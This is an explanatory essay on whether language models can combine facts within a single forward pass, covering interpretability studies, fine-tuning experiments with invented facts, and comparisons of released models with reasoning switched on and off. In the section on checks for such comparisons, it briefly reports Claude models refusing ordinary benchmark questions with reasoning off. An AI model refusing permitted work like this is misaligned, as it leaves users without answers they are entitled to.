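A popular explanation for the gap is that the weights of different layers hold different facts, and a model can use a fact about Lennon only if it has identified him before reaching a layer that holds that fact. Suppose the model identifies Lennon at layer 12, but the fact that he married Ono is in layers 5 to 10. The model then can't use the fact unless a later layer also holds it. Writing "John Lennon" avoids the problem because the name then passes through every layer again.

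This *layer-order account* differs from a depth limit. On this view, the model has plenty of layers for two lookups, but the facts it needs are stored in the wrong layers. Adding layers would help only if training put copies of those facts into them.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked for this order in six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers built 82,020 two-hop questions from the public database Wikidata. To exclude questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, they dropped those it still answered correctly without the song title or without the word "performer", or their equivalents in other questions.

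Their main tool, *Patchscopes*, uses the model to interpret its own activations. They copied the activations at one word and one layer into a second prompt, which listed names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ended in a placeholder. If the model continued by describing John Lennon, they concluded that the copied activations represented Lennon.

In questions that the 32-layer Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, at the last word of the song title or its equivalent. The answer became readable at layer 13.5 on average, at the last word of the prompt. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the averages were 27.1 and 30.7. However, the method revealed the bridge in only 46% of the correctly answered questions for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

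If models fail because the bridge appears too late, it should appear in later layers on questions they get wrong. It did in four models, including Llama 3 8B, where the average layer was 8.9 for correct answers and 11.9 for incorrect ones. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier on questions they got wrong.

Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures by *back-patching*. They ran the question once, copied the activations at one position from a later layer into an earlier one, and let the pass continue from there. The information then passes again through the lower layers, where the facts are stored. This corrected 32% to 66% of the model's wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

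That is an upper estimate, because they counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and with so many attempts, disturbing the computation might sometimes promote an answer that was already a close second. The result would be stronger if one pair, chosen in advance, had repaired a similar share. The result still suggests that many of these failures do not come from missing knowledge, since back-patching adds no knowledge.

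### Answers that become readable before the bridge

The order is less clear on longer questions. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B and found the expected order on two-hop questions. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They call this *layer-order inversion*.

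Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many loosely related entities at once, partly from the last words of the question, and that attention in later layers picks one. The answer could then appear before the first bridge, which would be impossible if the model worked out the links strictly in order. If a question ends by asking for a head of government, the names of a few famous ones may become readable long before the model has identified the country.

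The evidence is weaker than the name suggests. In GPT-J, the steps of four-hop questions appeared in the expected order on average, from the first bridge at layer 5.4 to the answer at layer 9.5. The set of correct answers included any question where the model got the whole question and each part right, so some of the answers may have been easy to guess. Activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. When Liu and colleagues disturbed the early activations at the last few words, the probability of the right answer fell sharply in GPT-J but much less in Llama 3 8B, where disturbing the activations at the subject of the question had more effect. The early guess therefore seems to matter little in Llama 3 8B, the better of the two models.

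The layer-order account still holds for two-hop questions despite this challenge. On longer questions, the model probably reaches some correct answers by combining lookup with educated guessing, in which case it performs fewer steps than the question has hops.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Testing a model on invented facts can rule out shortcuts, whereas real facts always leave some doubt because nobody can check every text the model has learned from. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model in one document that Russ's spouse is Hay and in another that Hay was born in Showing, and no text connects Russ with Showing. If the model can correctly name the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it must have combined the two facts.

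Researchers have trained several models this way, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The training data stated each fact in 30 different wordings and included solved two-hop questions about other invented people, some with written steps and some with only the answer. The researchers then tested the models on people for whom the training data had contained only the single facts. The models did well when they wrote out the steps, but without them they got nothing right and assigned the correct answer no higher probability than an answer shuffled in from another question. The probability comparison would have detected even a slight tendency towards the right answer.

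The same experiments also tested the layer-order account by forcing the model, during fine-tuning, to store the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones. This made no difference. A further experiment rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the pass. The model learned to do this on its training questions but not on new ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve. Facts in the wrong layers therefore cannot be the only obstacle, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

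Models did better under two other conditions. In the first, they were given both facts together, either in one training document or in the prompt. But when both facts are in one document, Russ and Showing appear close together, and the model can simply learn to associate them. In the prompt version, Llama 3 8B had to pick the right pair of facts from a list that also covered ten unrelated trios, and got some of these questions right.

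The second condition combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, fine-tuning taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and the test asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model correctly answered more than 99% of questions about the invented fact, roughly 65% of those about the real one, and about 20% of the combined questions. The model needed to know the real fact to answer a combined question, so it could have answered at most roughly 65% of them, and it answered about three in ten of those.

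Such a model can clearly combine facts it learned separately, but the reason it can do so with Scala and not with Hay is less clear.

### The same name as output and as input

One possible explanation is that a model represents a name differently when it produces the name and when it reads it. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay shapes an internal state that makes "Hay" the likely next word. Learning that Hay was born in Showing shapes what the model does after reading the word "Hay". Nothing in this training requires the two representations to match. When the model writes "Hay" and reads it back, the mismatch disappears. On this view, the written step helps by turning an output into an input, rather than by adding depth to the computation.

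In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. They trained the models on single facts of the form "a leads to b" and "b leads to c", then tested whether they could produce c given a. A standard transformer failed. To find out why, the researchers took its activations from when it was about to produce b and inserted them where it would normally read b. It still could not produce c, so its internal representation of b as an output did not work as an input.

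They then added examples in which the model reads b and has to output b. This *identity bridge* contains no new facts, but it forces the model to connect the two uses of the name. With these examples, models of several modern designs answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly in the simplest setting, although they had not been trained on any two-hop questions. When only some bridge entities had such an example, the share of questions answered correctly was close to the share of bridge entities that had one.

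Lin and colleagues got the same effect with a one-layer model that cannot perform two lookups in sequence, so the effect need not mean that a model has learned to take two steps. Each word in the question adds a score to every possible output, and the model picks the output with the highest total. The made-up scores below show how this can work with two bridges, b₁ and b₂, and two answers, c₁ and c₂. The relation r₁ leads from a to b, and r₂ leads from b to c.

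| Word in the question | b₁ | b₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, after training with the identity bridge | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁, after training without it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| r₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For the two-hop question, the model adds the scores of a₁, r₁ and r₂. With the identity bridge, the totals are 4, 2, 6 and 5, and c₁ has the highest. Without it, they are 4, 2, 5 and 5, so c₁ and c₂ tie and the model can only pick between them at random.

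The correct answer depends on the score of 1 that a₁ gives to c₁. No training example requires this score. It arises because gradient descent tends to find solutions in which related words share a pattern of scores. The identity bridge raises the score b₁ gives to itself, and the second fact raises the score b₁ gives to c₁. Training must also raise the score a₁ gives to b₁, so a₁ ends up with the whole pattern, including the raised score for c₁. (In the paper's proof, this tendency is a bias toward score tables with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values.) Training has thus formed a direct link from a₁ to c₁, and the pass that answers the question only has to use that link.

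The shortcut works less well when each subject has more relations, and therefore more possible bridges. As Lin and colleagues increased the number of relations, up to nine, accuracy fell in both the one-layer model and the deeper transformers. They take the parallel decline as a sign that the deeper models use much the same shortcut as the one-layer model. They also report that in fine-tuned mainstream language models, correct two-hop answers correlate with a direct association between subject and answer.

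This complicates the result with Scala. Pretraining text repeats real names constantly, which gives a model something like an identity bridge for them. That would explain why a real second fact helps. But it also means that fine-tuning on "her favourite language is Scala" could build a direct link from the person to Scala's creator. The model would then have combined the facts during training rather than during the forward pass. The 20% is good evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the steps, but it doesn't show when they do it.

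Controlled experiments usually train a model only on the answers to its questions, whereas language models learn to predict every token of a text. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested the effect of this difference on questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. When trained on every token, a standard transformer and a looped transformer both answered almost none of them. The looped transformer runs through its layers a second time, which gives it room for another lookup.

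A looped design called *Baton* did much better. It turns the bridge into a token's input form before the second run. When trained only on answers, two of its three variants answered nearly all the questions. This result is more consistent with a mismatch between outputs and inputs than with a shortage of layers. However, when Baton was trained on every token, its accuracy on these questions rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, even though the model could still recall both facts.

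### One trillion tokens and seven sentences

These experiments all involve facts stored in the weights. A prompt can also supply every fact, so that attention can find them without relying on what a particular layer has stored. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on models of up to 8 billion parameters that he had pretrained himself on at least a trillion tokens of text each. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, and three more say that three other people were each born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

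Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, with a score of about 50%, or 25% after correction for guessing. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text in with the sentences. The other models, which included smaller transformers and several designs without ordinary attention, stayed within five points of guessing even without the extra text. All the models scored above 99% on a single lookup, in which five sentences gave five birth years and the question asked for one of them.

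The larger transformers have 32 layers, far more than two lookups should require. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work, transformers with under 100 million parameters quickly learned multi-hop retrieval from a prompt when their training included examples of it. They also had small extra connections between neighbouring tokens, as did half of the large transformers. The large models therefore probably struggle because ordinary web text does little to teach the second hop. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining because he expects the skill to be hard to teach afterwards, but his experiment did not test this advice.

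### Chains in the prompt and chains in memory

Finished models released in 2026 are much better at two-hop questions when the facts are in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared facts in the prompt with facts in memory. They report results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of large open models, with reasoning switched off. They drew chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, 200 of each length. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" has two hops. To make shortcuts less likely, they removed chains in which Wikidata links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain.

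In the *memory* condition, the prompt contained only the question, and the test included a chain only if the model correctly answered a separate question about each of its facts. In the *prompt* condition, the prompt stated all the facts but gave every entity an invented name, so the model could not answer from memory. The prompt also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations. A model that picked one of the 17 end points at random would be right about 6% of the time.

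| Hops | Facts in the prompt, invented names | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | At least 94% | Not stated |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | At most 12% |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

On two-hop chains, every model was right every time when the facts were in the prompt, but wrong on 36% to 63% of chains when it had to recall them. The models had access to every fact in both conditions, so the number of hops alone doesn't set the limit.

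There could still be a depth limit if recalling a fact takes more layers than finding it in the prompt. That is plausible, since the bridge entity in Llama 3 8B became readable only after about nine layers. But "two hops" would then not describe a fixed amount of computation, and a limit measured in hops on one kind of question would be weak evidence about the limit on another.

We would also expect this contrast if facts were stored in the wrong layers. Attention can look up a statement in the prompt at many layers, but a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that hold it. The contrast also fits the mismatch between outputs and inputs, because the bridge entity's name appears as text in both statements in the prompt, so the model can match the two occurrences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

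In a third condition, the prompt included the facts with their real names, and accuracy on long chains was highest. At six hops, it ranged from 36% to 71%. Even the lowest figure is higher than the sum of the best results with invented names (29%) and from memory (6%). The models may be using memory to check or skip some steps. Real names also make some answers more plausible than others, which helps a model guess.

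### Kimi from three to six hops

With invented names, Kimi's accuracy fell as the chains got longer, from 99% on three-hop chains to 81% on four-hop chains, 58% on five-hop chains and 29% on six-hop chains.

Kimi's accuracy falls from 99% on three-hop chains to 29% on six-hop chains, a larger drop than a constant error rate per hop would produce. If the rate were constant and one error spoiled the answer, 99% accuracy at three hops would mean a success rate of 0.99^(1/3), or 99.7%, per hop, and therefore 0.99², or 98%, accuracy at six. Accuracy of 29% at six hops would mean a success rate of 81.4% per hop, and therefore only 54% accuracy at three.

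The decline speeds up with every added hop:

| Added hop | Accuracy before and after | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 99% → 81% | 82% |
| Fifth | 81% → 58% | 72% |
| Sixth | 58% → 29% | 50% |

Correcting for the 6% expected from guessing makes the fall slightly steeper, with shares of 81%, 69% and 44%. The curve lies between steady decay and sudden collapse. A hard limit could still produce this curve if some chains reached the limit sooner than others, for example because the model can begin some lookups earlier.

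But longer chains also make the prompt harder to search. With 17 chains, a three-hop prompt contains 51 facts and a six-hop prompt contains 102, so the model has to find each fact among twice as many. Keeping the total number of facts constant while changing the chain length would separate the two effects. Training might also explain the curve, because a model trained on many questions with two or three links but few with six could produce the same curve even if it had more layers than it needed.

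### Two hops on a random graph

Accuracy can also fall at the second hop when all the information is in the prompt. In a separate test, Detkov and colleagues gave 15 open models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, a random network of 50 to 60 nodes. The prompt listed the links as pairs of two-letter labels. The questions concerned the nodes exactly one, two or three hops from a starting node, where the shortest path counts. The results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were typical:

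| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a given node is at this distance | 93–100% | Not stated | 49–56% |
| Count the nodes at this distance | 43–69% | At most 16% | At most 16% |
| Name one node at this distance | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
| List all nodes at this distance | 71–100% | At most 12% | At most 12% |

Naming one node is the most informative task, because counting and listing are hard for reasons besides combining facts. The models often miscounted even at one hop, which requires no combining.

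When asked to name a node three hops from the start, the models were right 12% to 24% of the time, which is no better than guessing at random. Each node has three links on average, so by a rough calculation a network of 55 nodes has about eight nodes two hops from the start and about 14 three hops away. A random guess would be right about 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three.

At two hops, a model that went to any neighbour of the starting node, and then to any neighbour of that node, would be right about 64% of the time. It would be wrong when it returned to the start or landed on a direct neighbour. The best of the three models scored 40%, so these models mostly failed to follow two links at all, although the same model families were perfect on two-hop chains of stated facts.

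Two differences may explain why the network is so much harder than a chain. First, a chain specifies each step. For example, *Jaws* has one director, and the word "director" shows which statement to look for. On the network, the model first has to choose one of several equally good neighbours, and if its attention spreads over all of them, the resulting blend matches none of their links well. Second, bare pairs of letters are less like ordinary text than sentences about directors and birth years, so the models may have been trained on fewer similar examples. The published results don't show which difference matters more, but either would make the difficulty of a hop depend on much more than the number of hops before it.

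Detkov and colleagues report results only with reasoning switched off, so their figures are direct accuracies and cannot be used to calculate a reasoning gain. A large gain seems likely on the memory chains, because each model had already correctly answered a separate question about each fact, and written steps would turn the chain into a series of such questions. It is much less certain that models with reasoning would be near-perfect at listing every node three hops away in a network of 60.

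## The same released model with reasoning switched on and off

A direct way to measure a reasoning gain is to give one released model the same questions with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning off with the developer's setting only stops the model from writing hidden reasoning before its visible answer, and at some providers it doesn't stop this completely. It also doesn't limit the model to one forward pass.

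### What "off" means

OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort setting from "none" to "max", according to the provider overview in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. For three strong open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open, the overview lists no level below "low".

Whether users can turn off hidden reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, depends on the Claude model. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 allow it. Four newer models, Fable 5 and 5.1 and Mythos 5 and 5.1, return an error if a user tries to turn it off, according to *Adaptive thinking*, an AWS guide for users of its cloud service. Opus 5 still allows it with some restrictions. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request with no thinking setting runs without thinking on Opus 4.8 but with thinking on Opus 5, so a researcher who reuses old code could easily compare an "off" run with an "on" run by accident. Anthropic's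 *Steering thinking* explains that even when thinking is on, Claude may skip it for simple questions at low and medium effort.

Google does not let users switch thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro. On Gemini 3 Flash, the "minimal" setting makes thinking unlikely but possible, according to Google's Japanese developer documentation (*Gemini が考えています*). The older Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts a budget of zero, according to the documentation for the GeminiEx programming library (*Gemini.Validation.ThinkingConfig*). Gemini 2.5 Pro does not, so Tomlinson and colleagues could only reduce its budget to 128 tokens. A model that writes one letter for each arrow it follows could still follow dozens of arrows within that budget.

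When a model's reasoning can't be switched off, outsiders can only compare more reasoning with less. For example, according to the figures in *Exstill*, increasing the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 raises its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Because the model reasons at both settings, we learn almost nothing from this comparison about what it can do in a single forward pass.

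### Working inside the answer

A model with its hidden reasoning off can still reason in the visible answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested the open model Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model solved 24% of them in its "no-think" mode and 63% in its thinking mode. But the no-think answers still averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 11,394 with thinking, and one of them contained the kind of "wait" typical of a chain of thought. The 39-point gap therefore compares two modes that both reason at length, one more than the other. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the no-think mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking.

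Writing out steps in the visible answer can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model, solved 39.4% of problems from the HMMT mathematics competition with reasoning off and 60.6% when the prompt asked for visible steps.

Training can blur the two modes further. Developers often train a model in its no-think mode by rewarding correct answers, and its accuracy in that mode rises. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of this rise to thinking-mode behaviour leaking into no-think mode. The paper also mentions an earlier training method that produced no-think answers nearly as long as thinking ones. A new model that scores better than its predecessor with reasoning off may have improved at computing in a single pass, or it may just be writing more.

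Some answers also contain the reasoning steps. If a question asks for a sequence of events, the model can use each event it writes to work out the next. Only a one-token answer with nothing before it, such as "yes" or "no", must come from a single forward pass.

### Checks on the comparison

A sound comparison therefore begins with the answer format. Jiang and Zhai's prompts ended with an instruction to answer only yes or no. They also report that GPT-5.4 used zero reasoning tokens with reasoning set to "none", but that count covers only hidden reasoning. The limit of 1,024 output tokens still allowed the model to write out its working in the visible answer, so researchers should report the length of that answer too.

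A strict limit on length can cause the opposite problem. When Jiang and Zhai limited Google's Gemma-4-31B to 20 tokens, it often began writing out its reasoning and ran out of room. On lines of 128 people, this happened with 29% of the original prompts and 84% of the reworded ones, and each counted as a wrong answer. The model's low score reflected its failure to follow the format, because when it did answer, on lines of up to 128 people, it was 93% to 100% correct on all the relations described in ordinary words.

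Token limits can also distort results with reasoning on. Qwen3.5-27B had up to 24,000 tokens for thinking, and 100.0% of the answers it finished to the original prompts were correct. Counting unfinished answers as wrong reduces that to 87.0%. The model scored 81.4% without thinking in the main experiment, so its gain is about 19 points if unfinished answers are excluded and 6 if they are included. Neither number is obviously right, since the questions it finished were probably the easier ones.

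A drop in refusals can look like a reasoning gain. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find consecutive words containing certain strings of letters in a very long list. It was right 53% of the time without reasoning and 87% with it, but every miss was a refusal. When they asked for all such sequences, although there was still only one, the scores were 90% and 99%. This small change in wording reduced the gain from 34 points to 9. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question with reasoning off that it answered with reasoning on.

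Both runs should use the same model and the same prompts, but many published comparisons pair two separately trained models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Correcting for chance also matters, especially on yes/no questions. Sending identical prompts twice helps too, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. When Jiang and Zhai did this with GPT-5, it gave the same answer only 93.7% of the time.

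### GPT-5.4 at four levels of effort

Jiang and Zhai's study of people standing in a line passes most of these checks. For each of nine line lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people, they generated 200 matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair described the same line and asked the same question, but the second reversed some sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". Agreement is the share of pairs in which the model gave the same answer both times.

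| Effort | Original wording | Reworded | Agreement | Reasoning tokens, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 1,014 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1,641 |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2,052 |

Low effort added 20.6 points, or 41 after correction for guessing, and eliminated nine out of ten errors. It was less reliable on the longest lines, where agreement fell to 78.0% at 1,024 people, while medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect. High effort scored 99.9%, or about two errors in 1,800 questions.

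The token counts hint at how the model uses its reasoning. The shortcut described earlier, finding the one sentence about a person at the end of the line, should take a few dozen tokens at any length. But even at low effort, GPT-5.4 used four or five tokens per person on lines that average 227 people, so it probably often works its way along the line. If it tries to do the same without writing out its reasoning, it may run out of layers on a task that a single lookup would solve. It would then fail partly because it didn't find the better method.

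The results get much worse at 2,048 people:

| Effort | Original wording | Reworded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

The model did slightly worse at low effort than with no reasoning. Its high agreement at low effort is misleading, because the paper's chance-corrected figure implies that the model gave one of the two answers about 90% of the time, though it does not show which one. At high effort, the model wrote more than 16,000 reasoning tokens per reworded prompt and still got a third of the answers wrong. The token limit cut off none of these answers.

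These results don't show whether GPT-5.4 reaches a limit between 1,024 and 2,048 people, because the placement of the reworded sentences changed along with the length of the line. In lines of up to 1,024 people, the reworded sentences all came from the back of the line, whereas at 2,048 they were scattered along it. Placement made a difference even on shorter lines. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 got 82.6% of reworded prompts right when the changes were at the back but 74.9% when they were scattered. Jiang and Zhai ran the higher effort levels on shorter lines only with the changes at the back, so GPT-5.4's near-perfect score on reworded prompts at high effort may not hold for scattered changes, even at 500 people.

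### Questions that stay hard with reasoning

Even with reasoning on, accuracy often stays well below 100%, and in several studies the remaining errors seem to come from the questions. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests models on sentences with up to six clauses nested inside one another. An example with two nested clauses is "The glass that the waiter that the cook called dropped broke." The reader must match each noun with its verb from the inside out: the cook called, the waiter dropped, the glass broke. Half of the sentences describe plausible events, and the others have the same structure but odd content, such as mailmen prescribing medicine.

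The hardest questions ask which events led to something, or what followed from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained a lot on these from thinking:

| Nested clauses | Plausible, off | Plausible, on | Implausible, off | Implausible, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 73.3% | 51.2% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 38.3% | 74.6% | 29.4% | 79.2% |
| 6 | 18.0% | 58.8% | 15.6% | 60.8% |

Accuracy on plausible sentences with six clauses rose from 18.0% to 58.8%. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning helps but cannot overcome a fundamental limit on processing structure.

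The first row makes that doubtful. With one nested clause there is hardly any structure to process, yet 42% of the answers on implausible sentences were still wrong with thinking on, slightly more than with six clauses. The questions are a more likely cause. One question, about a dog that barked after a mailman startled it, asks for the consequence of the dog's involvement. The expected answer is "none", but a sensible reader could answer that the dog barked. The scoring also compares free text with a fixed answer, which leaves more room for disagreement.

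The "off" results also come from more than one pass, because the correct answer to a question about six nested clauses may be a series of events, which the model can write out one by one. Its accuracy without thinking falls steadily with depth, so nesting clearly makes the task harder, but we can't tell how much of that difficulty arises in one pass. Thinking also lowered some scores. On medium questions about implausible sentences with one clause, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.5%. These questions include counting the people or things in the sentence, and in some traces the model found the right number and then rejected it.

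The gain can also be close to zero. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 301 questions that clinicians had written about patients' health records. An AI model had sorted the questions by the number of hops they needed, from looking up the patient's allergies (one hop) to summarising all specialist consultations (four). Overall accuracy was 24.6% without extended thinking and 26.6% with it. Without extended thinking, accuracy fell from 30.6% on one-hop questions to 17.6% on four-hop questions, and with it, accuracy fell from 34.2% to 19.6%.

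There were only 42 three-hop questions, and the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on them with thinking runs from 10% to 33%. But the data exclude the possibility that thinking entirely removed the decline in accuracy with extra hops. Without thinking, each extra hop multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72, so thinking would have to multiply that factor by 1/0.72, or about 1.39, to cancel the decline. Basu estimates this multiplier at 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.13, well below 1.39.

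Basu sees a gap in the model's ability to combine facts, which extra reasoning doesn't close. But the model reasoned very little, averaging only 70 tokens on one-hop questions and 136 on four-hop ones out of a budget of 3,000. Raising the budget to 16,000 hardly changed this. The model also got two-thirds of the one-hop questions wrong, though these don't require combining facts. Basu had cut every record to 8,000 characters, which may have removed some of the answers. In more than half of the one-hop cases without thinking, the model gave no relevant answer, as one would expect if the fact was missing. Basu argues against this explanation because most questions passed a word-overlap check for answerability and because records four times as long didn't help. However, shared words don't guarantee that the answer is there, and even the longer extracts may have left it out.

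A model may also lack a skill that the question needs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 85 visual puzzles. Raising its reasoning effort from "none" to "xhigh" increased the cost per puzzle nearly a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%, or seven more puzzles. The paper attributes the failures to the model's inability to get the right evidence from the image, and reasoning about the wrong evidence doesn't help much.

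### Searches that run out of tokens

The question is much less ambiguous with Jain and Velingker's long lists. In their main task, the model gets a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings and has to find five consecutive strings that are in alphabetical order. They made sure that each list contains exactly one such run.

| Task | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, high | GPT-5.4, off | GPT-5.4, high |
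|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 25% | 97% | 2% | 62% |
| Same, with eight scattered decoys | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, with the decoys next to the target | 30% | 98% | 5% | 70% |
| Find the longest run | 5% | 23% | 0% | 12% |

Each decoy is a run of five with two neighbouring words in the wrong order.

The limit of 16,000 output tokens explains much of the failure with reasoning on. The list alone takes about 128,000 tokens, so a model cannot copy out even an eighth of it. When Jain and Velingker raised the limit to 128,000 for GPT-5.4, its score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. A higher limit doesn't always help. On five queries where Opus 4.6 had run out of room, they raised its limit to 64,000 tokens, and it either ran out again or refused to answer after writing 50,000 to 60,000.

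It is harder to explain why GPT-5.4 almost never succeeds without reasoning. The task does not seem to need many serial steps. A circuit could compare all neighbouring words at the same time and then look for four correct comparisons in a row, and a longer list would need more comparisons but no more depth. Length alone doesn't explain the failure either, because on lists with about the same number of tokens, the model found words containing certain letters 96% of the time with reasoning off. When any of the models gave a wrong answer, even its first word was wrong, so earlier words in the answer can't have caused the error.

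Each random string is about five tokens long, and the model must know the letters in those tokens to put the strings in order. It may never have learned to compare the spelling of neighbouring strings at thousands of places at once. That would be a discovery limit, or perhaps a limit on how much detail each position can hold. The results make a simple shortage of layers an unlikely explanation.

### Where reasoning models collapse

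Near-perfect accuracy with reasoning can also depend on the problems being small. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96% and 99% on the hard part of NLGraph, a benchmark in which a model must find a path through a network. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, calculated that these problems have an average lookahead of at most about 1.8, so a model usually must look only a link or two ahead to choose the right direction. They then built networks with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 links leading out of the starting point.

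The accuracy of every model the researchers tested fell to zero. R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than the models without reasoning training, but their accuracy dropped at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and earlier when there were more branches. When the researchers turned the same networks into logical statements and asked only for the next step of a proof, accuracy declined at much shorter lookaheads, between about 10 and 64. Some of the remaining accuracy came from guessing, as it levelled off near a half with two possible next steps and near a quarter with four.

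The token limit was rarely the cause here. R1 and o3-mini tended to write less as the lookahead grew. Rameshkumar and colleagues read a sample of 20 traces in which R1 had wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15, it had overlooked a link in the prompt that it needed partway along the path. In the other five, it had missed one of the branches at the start, and then usually followed the wrong branch correctly.

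A chain of thought divides a search into many small lookups, but each lookup still has to succeed within a single pass. A model that gets 99% of its lookups right and never notices a mistake would complete only 37% of 100-link paths and 5% of 300-link paths. This calculation is probably too simple, since models can check their work and may also give up early. But another result fits this explanation. The models failed on long chains without branches when the links were shuffled, but were nearly perfect when the links were listed in path order, so that the next link was always the next item in the list.

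These models are from 2025, and newer ones probably get further, but their accuracy can still collapse. When Jain and Velingker gave GPT-5.4 lists of 60,000 short words instead of 26,000 longer ones, keeping the number of tokens in the text the same, its accuracy at high effort fell from 92% to 10%. The output budget may again be the cause, because 128,000 tokens allow about five tokens per word for 26,000 words but only two for 60,000.

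### From the size of the gain to its cause

With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scores nearly perfectly on lines of up to 1,024 people, so missing knowledge and unclear questions can't explain its errors with reasoning off. Those errors could still come from misreading, because a model that answers immediately can't restate a confusing sentence in writing and has to rely on its first interpretation.

A partial gain doesn't rule out missing knowledge or unclear questions for the set as a whole, but the same argument works for individual questions. If a model gets a question right in all ten attempts with reasoning and in none without, it clearly had what it needed to answer that question. A researcher could study only such questions. Madhusudan and colleagues ran each question ten times without thinking but, because of the cost, only once with it, so they have repeated attempts for only half of this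 comparison.

Even a saturated score doesn't show what went wrong in the single pass. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 loses accuracy on a line of people, where one lookup would be enough, and on a search for alphabetical order, where all the comparisons could run in parallel. GPT-5.2 loses accuracy on majority, which needs little depth but much communication, and GPT-5.4 also fails on longer star graphs, where trained models mostly showed a discovery limit. These gaps look alike even though the tasks make different demands. Switching reasoning on gives the model extra passes, a place to store intermediate results and a chance to reread the question, and it also lets the model answer in the way its training rewarded. We can't tell from the score which of these made the difference.

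## Models built to decide in one pass

Most language models can still work through a problem in their visible answer when reasoning is turned off. A *decision model* can't do this because it writes no text. It receives a description of a situation, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. As long as it uses only one forward pass, it can't rely on written intermediate steps.

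### Jev and its open replicas

The best-known decision model is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026. It is meant for small choices inside software, such as which queue a support ticket belongs in or whether a command is safe to run. TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) points out that Jev's architecture and training data are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the company's claim that Jev decides in a single pass. For questions with many options, TypeSafe itself describes a two-stage procedure that first scores the options separately and then chooses among them.

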